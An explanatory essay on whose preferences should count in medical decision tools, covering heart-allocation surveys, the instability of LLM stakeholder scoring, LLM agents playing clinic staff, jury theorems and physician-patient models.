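A national policy for allocating donor hearts has to satisfy many parties with a single rule. The current American policy sorts patients into tiers by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to build a policy from people's stated values instead.

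In earlier surveys, people chose which of two patients should come first, or which patient characteristic should matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of whole policies. In one question, the choice was between policies that gained 9.7 and 10.4 years of life per heart and also differed in waiting-list deaths, distance travelled and other results. Comparing results separates what people want from their guesses about how to get it, which is useful when patients and clinicians know different things about medicine.

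The survey went to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, answering about 40 questions on average, and another 22 gave up. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate. The published demographics cover age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether anyone was a transplant patient or a clinician.

The method estimates a weight for each of six outcomes, with each person's weights adding up to 1:

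| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

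The respondents differed widely. The weight they gave to patients who are hard to match has a standard deviation larger than its mean of 0.10. Since weights can't be negative, a few people cared a great deal about these patients while most gave them very little weight, so the mean probably describes hardly anyone.

Zilberstein and colleagues combined the 26 sets of weights by taking their mean, which they describe as one of many possible methods. This amounts to adding up everyone's utility, the kind of rule Harsanyi's theorem supports, and it requires a common scale. The paper's formula first scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives more total weight to people who care about many outcomes. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six outcomes. Years of life then gets 41 per cent of the combined weight, but it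 would get 58 per cent if each person's weights were scaled to add up to 1 instead.

The team then trained a program to allocate hearts according to the mean weights, and simulated it on American data from April to December 2019:

| Outcome | Current policy | Most life-years first | Trained on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
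| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplants, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplants, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The trained policy reached 95 per cent of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy. This difference is little help in choosing an aggregation rule, because the trained policy beats the current one on every outcome except distance. Almost anyone in the survey would therefore prefer it, however the researchers had combined the respondents' weights.

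The weights matter more in the comparison with the policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life. That policy does slightly better on years of life and on transplants within a year, but worse on both measures of fairness. Someone who cared only about years of life would choose it. A committee could avoid a lot of argument by first looking for options that improve nearly every measure, then debating the weights only for the choices that remain.

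### Setting the weights before scoring the options

A developer could also ask a language model to judge how good each plan is for everyone involved. The model then has to estimate how satisfied each party would be and decide how much each party counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second task is a source of error, based on tests with travel plans for groups of two to eight people.

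The researchers rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways that left its content unchanged, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. The scores should have stayed the same, but in one case reordering the travellers moved the score from 3.5 to 5.5, although the model gave identical scores to identical text.

To find out how much of this came from the weights, Zheng and colleagues had a model state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. They then calculated the shift caused by the weights alone:

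shift = sum over travellers of (weight this time − average weight) × satisfaction

The shift is zero if everyone is equally satisfied and grows as their satisfaction diverges, so unstable weights do the most damage when the groups disagree. In the three-plan example, B scores 5 whatever the weights are. But if the patients' weight drifts from 0.5 to 0.6, A rises from 6.5 to 7.2 and C falls from 6 to 5.4.

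With eight travellers, the average shift was 14 per cent of the typical spread in scores between versions of the same plan, and one shift in twenty exceeded about 38 per cent. But overall, changes in the weights explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Most of the variation came from unstable estimates of satisfaction, which fixed weights can't correct.

The proposed remedy fixes the weights before the model receives any plan, then estimates each person's satisfaction separately. It gives more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet. In the paper's illustration, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, which average 0.72. The first has the most requirements and gets a weight of 0.67, so the plan's score drops to 0.55.

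Fixing the weights improved stability, but the choice of weights made little difference. When the model chose the weights each time, the variance between versions of a plan was 1.58 times as large with eight travellers as with two. The ratio was 1.20 with equal weights and 1.18 with the proposed weights. A travel planner trained with the full method did better on the group's overall satisfaction and fairness than planners trained with three other scoring methods. None of those three used separate estimates with equal weights, so the test doesn't show whether favouring people with demanding requirements contributed to the benefit.

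The order of the steps is useful for a treatment recommender because a committee that sets the weights before it sees the scores can't adjust the weights, deliberately or not, to favour a drug it already likes. Copying the weights would be riskier, because a group could gain influence by listing more requirements.

### Language models standing in for patients and providers

Some researchers have language models play the groups. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the preferences these agents report are reliable enough to use, but does not compare them with the preferences of real patients or staff.

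In the first experiment, three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an outpatient clinic's intake, provider and scheduling staff. Each rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw each other's ratings, and in another they also exchanged arguments. A third version used no language model after the first ratings and instead moved each agent's ratings 35 per cent of the way towards the group's average in every round.

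Before the discussion, each agent gave more relative weight than the others did to the criterion that went with its role. This was true in all 12 combinations of agent and clinic condition:

| Procedure | Role difference still clear | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Mechanical averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

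After exchanging ratings, the agents swapped priorities more often than they kept them. Discussion also did not reliably produce agreement, and when the clinic's description showed heavy overtime, the agents' weights ended up further apart than they began.

Mechanical averaging was almost certain to look much better in the table, because moving everyone the same fraction of the way towards the average shrinks the differences without changing their order. It also leaves the group's average rating unchanged, so the clinic could have taken the average at the start. Averaging still has the advantage that anyone can check what it did, while the discussion changed the agents' priorities in ways that are hard to predict or justify.

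In the second experiment, agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between ways of running an emergency department. Longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit shortened waiting times but used more resources. The researchers showed every pair of options in both orders. With the larger of two models, the patient and physician agents chose the option listed first in 82 per cent of the test comparisons, and the manager in 69 per cent. The physician agent chose the same option in both orders for only 29 per cent of pairs.

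For each role and model, the researchers also checked whether adding waiting times and opening hours predicted the agent's choices better than the order of the options alone. They found clear evidence that it did in only two of six cases, when the larger model acted as the patient and as the manager. A developer who used these choices to set a weight between patients and physicians would mostly be measuring a preference for the first row of a table. Stronger models may be less affected by order, but they would need the same check before anyone relied on them.

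### When nobody can agree on the weight

A committee can also choose without settling on an exact weight. Boresta and colleagues use a robust rule that takes a range of plausible weights, finds each option's worst score within that range, and chooses the option whose worst score is best. Applied to the three plans, it gives these results:

| Range of provider weights | Worst score, A | Worst score, B | Worst score, C | Choice |
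|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 5.1 | 5 | 4.8 | A |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | 4.2 | B |
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | B |

The last row is the same as the maximin rule, so maximin also suits a committee that has no idea how much each group should count and wants to guard against the worst case. The robust rule can choose plan B, which no single weight would select, but it still needs a common scale.

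In one of Boresta and colleagues' clinic examples, the average weights gave a schedule with 50 minutes of patient waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The robust rule gave one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Scored on the average weights, the robust schedule was about 3 per cent worse, but its worst case was about 4 per cent better. The two rules gave different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons.

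Before turning to a robust rule, a committee can check whether its disagreement about weights affects the decision. If one member would give providers a weight of 0.3 and another 0.5, both should choose plan A.

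## Whose preferences should count, and when is averaging justified?

How much a provider's ranking should count depends on what it expresses. A cardiologist who ranks the fortnightly injection above the daily tablet may have any of four things in mind, and they do not all have the same claim on a patient who is choosing her own drug:

| What the ranking expresses | What the cardiologist might think | Weight in the patient's own decision |
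|---|---|---|
| A belief about what the drug does | "The injection will prevent more heart attacks." | As much as the evidence supports, as information for the patient |
| A guess at what the patient wants | "She won't mind a needle twice a month." | None once the patient has said what she wants |
| The cardiologist's own values | "Avoiding a heart attack matters more than avoiding needles." | None as a vote, though she may argue for it |
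| An interest of the cardiologist or her hospital | "We already run an injection clinic." | None |

In a choice experiment, the cardiologist would tick the same box in all four cases. A separate provider model therefore mixes the four cases just as a pooled model does, and changing the mixing weight raises or lowers all of them together. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask providers separately what they expect the drug to do, what they think the patient would choose, and what they would choose themselves, and also record what the clinic gains from each option.

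### Beliefs, guesses and interests

Providers should influence the decision by sharing their knowledge with the patient. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes an American study of people with stable heart disease who were having a narrowed artery widened. Nearly 90 per cent believed that the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not.

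Patients often choose differently when they learn more. In a British trial on abnormal menstrual bleeding, 48 per cent of women receiving usual care had surgery, against 38 per cent of those who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid reduced the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75 to 58 per cent.

The cholesterol study's weights show how information could settle a disagreement without averaging. Patients prefer the tablet to the injection by 0.39 units of utility. They value the step from a 35 to a 60 per cent reduction in LDL at only 0.18 units, while physicians value it at 0.75. If patients valued the step less only because they didn't know what high LDL does, learning this would lead them to value it as physicians do. The injection's utility would then rise from 0.43 to 1.00, above the tablet's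 0.82, and patients would choose the injection themselves. (This again treats the two groups' utilities as if they were on one scale.) Adding the physicians' scores as well would count the same evidence twice. If the information raised the injection's utility by less than 0.39 units, patients would still prefer the tablet, but their choice would now be informed.

Once a patient has said what she wants, her provider's guess is no longer useful. According to figures that Mulley and colleagues cite, doctors believed that keeping the breast was a top priority for 71 per cent of breast cancer patients, but only 7 per cent of patients said so. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59 per cent by the patients' own account. The physicians in the German HIV study predicted their patients' priorities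 well, but a patient cannot tell whether her own doctor guesses well unless the doctor checks with her.

Mulley and colleagues recommend starting with a provisional "preference diagnosis", based on data from earlier patients with the same illness, and then revising it in conversation with the patient. A model fitted only to patients' preferences could supply that first guess, but a pooled model would supply a worse one because it would also include what physicians want.

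The same article warns doctors against asking themselves "What would I do in this situation?", and against assuming that the right treatment is the one they specialise in or the one their hospital delivers in high volume. In 2010, the rate of the artery procedure for people with stable angina varied nearly tenfold between English health authorities. Mulley and colleagues attribute such differences to uncertainty about what treatments do and what patients want, which leaves room for local resources to influence the decision. A provider's ranking may therefore partly reflect the equipment their hospital has, though this does not prove that anyone put income before patients.

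Some of these interests are legitimate. A nurse who would have to give 40 injections a day has a reasonable complaint, and the hospital should consider it when planning staffing, but the nurse's workload gives an individual patient no reason to prefer tablets.

### Why averaging works for facts

Averaging makes good sense when several people estimate the same fact. The best-known argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, set it out, the theorem needs these conditions:

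1. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of them is correct whatever anybody thinks.
2. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50 per cent.
3. The voters are right or wrong independently of each other.

If the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each physician has a 60 per cent chance of making the right diagnosis, the majority in a group of three is right 65 per cent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 per cent, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

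Numerical estimates work in a similar way. The conditions, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, are that the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct on average. If physicians' estimates of a patient's heart attack risk are each typically off by 6 percentage points, the average of nine such estimates is typically off by only 2, because those that are too high partly offset those that are too low.

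Averaging does not cancel errors that have a common cause. If all nine physicians rely on a guideline that overstates the risk by 5 points, their average will be about 5 points too high, and asking 900 more physicians who use the same guideline won't help. Majority votes can also fail this way. If misleading evidence gives each of 101 voters only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

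Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this problem is hard to avoid. Voters who see the same evidence may be independent given that evidence, but sometimes it is misleading, and then most of them are probably wrong. Their version of the theorem assumes only that voters are competent more often than not across problems. Larger groups still do better, but even a very large group can be wrong.

Factual questions also have a correct way to weight people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, when voters are independent, the best rule gives more weight to more competent voters. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, each voter's weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's chance of being right. A specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time then has a weight of 2.20, and a colleague who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the specialist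 should outweigh five such colleagues but not six.

### Three physicians and 52 videos

A study of capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a pill-sized camera that films the bowel, gives a small example of averaging judgements about a fact. Gilabert, Malagelada and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Evaluation of Colon Cleanliness in Capsule Endoscopy Videos*, asked three physicians to score 52 ten-minute clips from 0 to 3 for how clearly the bowel wall was visible. They measured agreement by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement).

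| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Physicians with each other, average of three pairs | 0.546 |
| Model trained on the physicians' averaged scores, with those averaged scores | 0.586 |
| Three models, each trained on one physician, with that physician (average) | 0.607 |

Averaging suits this task because the scale defines a clean bowel by how much of its wall is visible. The physicians also differed in strictness, with average scores from 1.79 to 2.12, and averaging partly offsets those differences.

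The figures give only weak support for averaging, though. The 0.586 is the model's agreement with the averaged and rounded score, so it doesn't show that the model agreed with each physician better than the physicians agreed with one another. The order of the last two rows also depends on the classifier, since the model of the average had the higher kappa with two of the other five that Gilabert and colleagues tried. Because the study had no independent measure of how clean each bowel was, it cannot show whether the average was closer to the truth than any one physician's score.

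### Why the argument fails for values

A patient may want the tablet because she hates needles, while her physician would accept needles for a larger reduction in LDL. Neither is mistaken, so averaging their answers does not cancel out errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Without such an option, a larger survey makes the average more precise, but there is no correct answer for it to approach.

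Many medical decisions contain both a fact and a value, and it helps to separate them. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues about programs that read medical scans. Such a program estimates the probability of cancer, then recommends further investigation if the probability is above a threshold. The probability is an estimate of a fact. The threshold depends on how bad it would be to miss a cancer compared with having an unnecessary procedure:

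threshold = harm of an unnecessary procedure / (harm of an unnecessary procedure + harm of a missed cancer)

A patient who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure should be investigated when the probability of cancer is above 20 per cent, and a patient who thinks the reverse should be investigated when it is above 80 per cent. A program that averaged the two thresholds would recommend investigating both patients above 50 per cent and neither below it, so it would give one of them the wrong advice whenever the probability lay between 20 and 80 per cent. But averaging three radiologists' estimates of the probability could help both patients.

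Creel and colleagues want the program to report the probability and leave the threshold to a doctor who knows the patient's wishes. Patients in focus groups at two American universities also preferred to keep the doctor involved. These views are a reason to give doctors a part in the decision, but not to combine their own attitude to risk with the patient's.

There may be moral facts, including one about how much needles should matter compared with heart attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems could apply to such facts if they existed independently of the vote. Even then, physicians' shared training might lead them to make the same mistakes, and there is no agreed test of who judges such questions well. The correct answer might also be that different patients should take different drugs.

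Jury theorems also exist for people who vote on what is best for themselves. Under suitable conditions, the majority tends to find the option that is best for most of them. This can help a hospital that has to choose a single drug, but not a patient whose best option differs from the majority's. Majority voting also ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose.

Researchers can look for factual disagreement by giving patients and providers the same information and repeating the survey. Any disagreement that disappears was probably about facts. Any that remains may be about values, though patients might also have misunderstood or disbelieved the information. The wording of the information also matters because it can persuade people as well as inform them.

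### May a physician challenge the patient's values?

Mulley and colleagues treat the doctor as the expert on medicine and the patient as the expert on her own priorities. They do not conclude that doctors should simply accept the patient's first stated preference, which is an opinion based on what she knows at that moment. A patient who asks for a recommendation should get one based on what she would choose if she were fully informed.

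Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, think this kind of division is too simple. They describe four ideals:

- A paternalistic physician decides what is best and encourages the patient to consent.
- An informative physician supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice.
- An interpretive physician also helps the patient work out what she values.
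- A deliberative physician goes further and argues that some health-related values are better than others.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative physician. People are often unsure what they want, and they can reflect on their desires and change them. On this view, autonomy includes examining one's own values, and conversation with someone who knows the patient and the illness can help. Emanuel and Emanuel observe that physicians already do this when treating high cholesterol, urging patients who smoke to quit, eat differently and exercise before starting a drug, on the grounds that these patients should value their health more than they do.

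Their article also lists objections to the deliberative model: physicians have no special knowledge of how health compares with the other things in a person's life, the advice would depend on which physician the patient saw, patients come for treatment rather than moral discussion, and persuasion can become paternalistic. Emanuel and Emanuel answer that a deliberative physician aims to persuade, not impose, and that many patients already choose physicians partly for their values. Whether a physician persuades without imposing depends on the conversation. A frightened patient may agree because disagreeing with a doctor is hard, and most appointments are short.

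The deliberative ideal does not support a mixing weight for providers' values. Under that ideal, the physician's argument affects the decision only if it changes the patient's mind. If the patient listens, understands and still wants the tablet, Emanuel and Emanuel leave the decision with her. A formula that gives physicians a weight of 0.4 would still count their values after she had rejected them. A program could support deliberation by showing her the physician's ranking next to her own, with the reasons for the difference.

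Emanuel and Emanuel accept paternalism as an exception in emergencies, when stopping to obtain consent could cause irreversible harm. They do not accept an "instrumental" physician, who uses patients for another goal, such as the good of society or scientific progress. Their examples include the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A clinic that steers patients to injections to fill its appointments does far less harm, but it also serves a goal that is not the patient's.

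### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise another objection to combining preferences. They argue that the preferences a survey or training procedure collects are information about what people care about, and should not themselves be the goal.

Researchers use the word "preference" for several different things. A welfare preference concerns only what is good for the person who has it, while an all-things-considered preference also includes moral and social reasons. Researchers also use the word for judgements about one quality, such as whether a text is harmful. A patient who says which drug she would take is probably expressing a welfare preference. A physician who says which drug she would recommend may be judging medical quality, or weighing everything, including cost. Averaging the two answers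 treats them as answers to the same question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy it and vote for it, but it could still be right to give copyright holders a veto. They also suggest giving more weight to people who would suffer the harm, because this is fairer and because those people often know more about the harm. Either argument gives the patient a stronger claim than her physician on questions about needles and side effects, though the physician may still know more about what the drug does.

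Their alternative is for everyone affected to negotiate standards suited to the system's role. For a treatment recommender, patients and providers might agree that it must show the expected benefit in numbers, never hide a safe option because most people dislike it, and ask before assuming anything about needles. These rules are probably easier to agree on than an exact weight.

The proposal still requires preference data. A program that follows a rule to "serve the patient's priorities" needs data on what those priorities are, and a hospital with a limited budget still has to choose between drugs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that negotiations may fail, but think this matters less when each party can act separately without harming others. One patient's choice between two affordable drugs usually meets that condition.

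### The best case for pooling

Shared resources give a hospital a strong reason to combine patient and provider preferences, but only a weak reason to pool them in one model. A hospital that can afford only one of two drugs needs a single policy, and that policy affects staff and budgets as well as patients, so providers' values and workload deserve consideration. The hospital can still model each group separately and combine the results using a stated rule, which lets everyone see which group had to compromise.

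The shortage of provider data is a better argument for pooling. A small group's estimates can be so noisy that another group's estimates predict its preferences better. In the diabetes study, the weight for the largest reduction in blood sugar had a standard error of 0.13 for physicians and 0.09 for patients. Using the patients' estimate for physicians would reduce the expected squared error only if the true difference between the groups were less than √(0.13² − 0.09²), or about 0.09. The measured difference was 0.83, so the physicians' own estimate is better for this attribute, assuming the two scales are comparable.

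With only 20 physicians and a smaller disagreement, pooling could be reasonable as a temporary measure, although a model that pulls the groups' estimates together only as far as the data justify is usually better. The small number of physicians matters less for a patient's own decision, because she needs providers' knowledge, which should come from trials, rather than a precise estimate of their preferences.

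The last argument is that explicit weights invite lobbying. Once a hospital announces that providers count for 0.4, a professional association may demand 0.5, and a company that sells injections may support that demand. This is a real risk, but a lobby could also sway a pooled model by recruiting respondents (about 90 in the cholesterol example). Recruiting would be less visible than petitioning a committee, so pooling may hide lobbying without preventing it.

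A defender could still say that open conflict has drawbacks, and that a committee might spend a year arguing over a number that changes few decisions. That is fair, though the committee could use equal weights by default and argue only when a decision depends on the weights.

### Who may set the weight?

Choosing the weights for patient and physician preferences that make a program's predictions most accurate shows who usually gets their way, not who should. Suppose a hospital's records show that when patients and physicians disagreed, the physician's choice prevailed in seven cases out of ten. A program that always sided with the physician would predict those prescriptions with 70 per cent accuracy, and one that always sided with the patient would do so with 30 per cent. More records of the same kind would not show whether the physicians should have prevailed.

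Predicting a health outcome instead of a prescription still leaves the question of whose preferences count, because someone has to choose the outcome, as with the "true" outcome in PiPrO's simulation. A physician who forecasts heart attacks well deserves more weight on that question, but this skill doesn't entitle them to a say in how much a patient should mind needles.

In a decision about her own care, the patient should set how much weight her preferences get relative to her physician's, and she may give them little. A patient who says "Do whatever you would do" has given the physician's values full weight, and the program can respect that as long as she can change her mind. Whatever weights she sets, the physician can still refuse to prescribe a drug that would be unsafe for her. Refusing removes that drug from the options without changing the weights, and the choice among the remaining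 options then depends on the patient's preferences.

For a shared decision, neither patients nor providers alone should set the weight given to each group's preferences, because they would be judging their own claims. The developer shouldn't set it either, since it may sell to one group and be accountable to neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against letting a small set of actors decide how to weight everyone's preferences, and argue that the people affected should receive a justification they could not reasonably reject. A hospital could come fairly close to this standard with a committee of patients, providers and those responsible for the budget, which would publish the weight and its reasons before seeing the drugs' scores, and hear appeals.

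Developers often make these decisions by default. According to Stanford HAI, programmers often set the threshold in programs that read scans, and the doctor may not see the threshold or the probability.

General-purpose language models also have built-in priorities. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave a US-based panel of 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options that favoured different values, such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. Twelve language models also answered each dilemma ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the dilemmas, and its answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians than on the others.

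Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. But Chandak and colleagues emphasise the risk that one model could apply its priorities to millions of patients, whereas a physician with unusual priorities affects only her own.

Because the physicians disagreed, asking "the profession" to set a weight would not produce one answer. The panel also included no patients, so the study cannot show whether a model that resembles a typical doctor also resembles the people it would advise.
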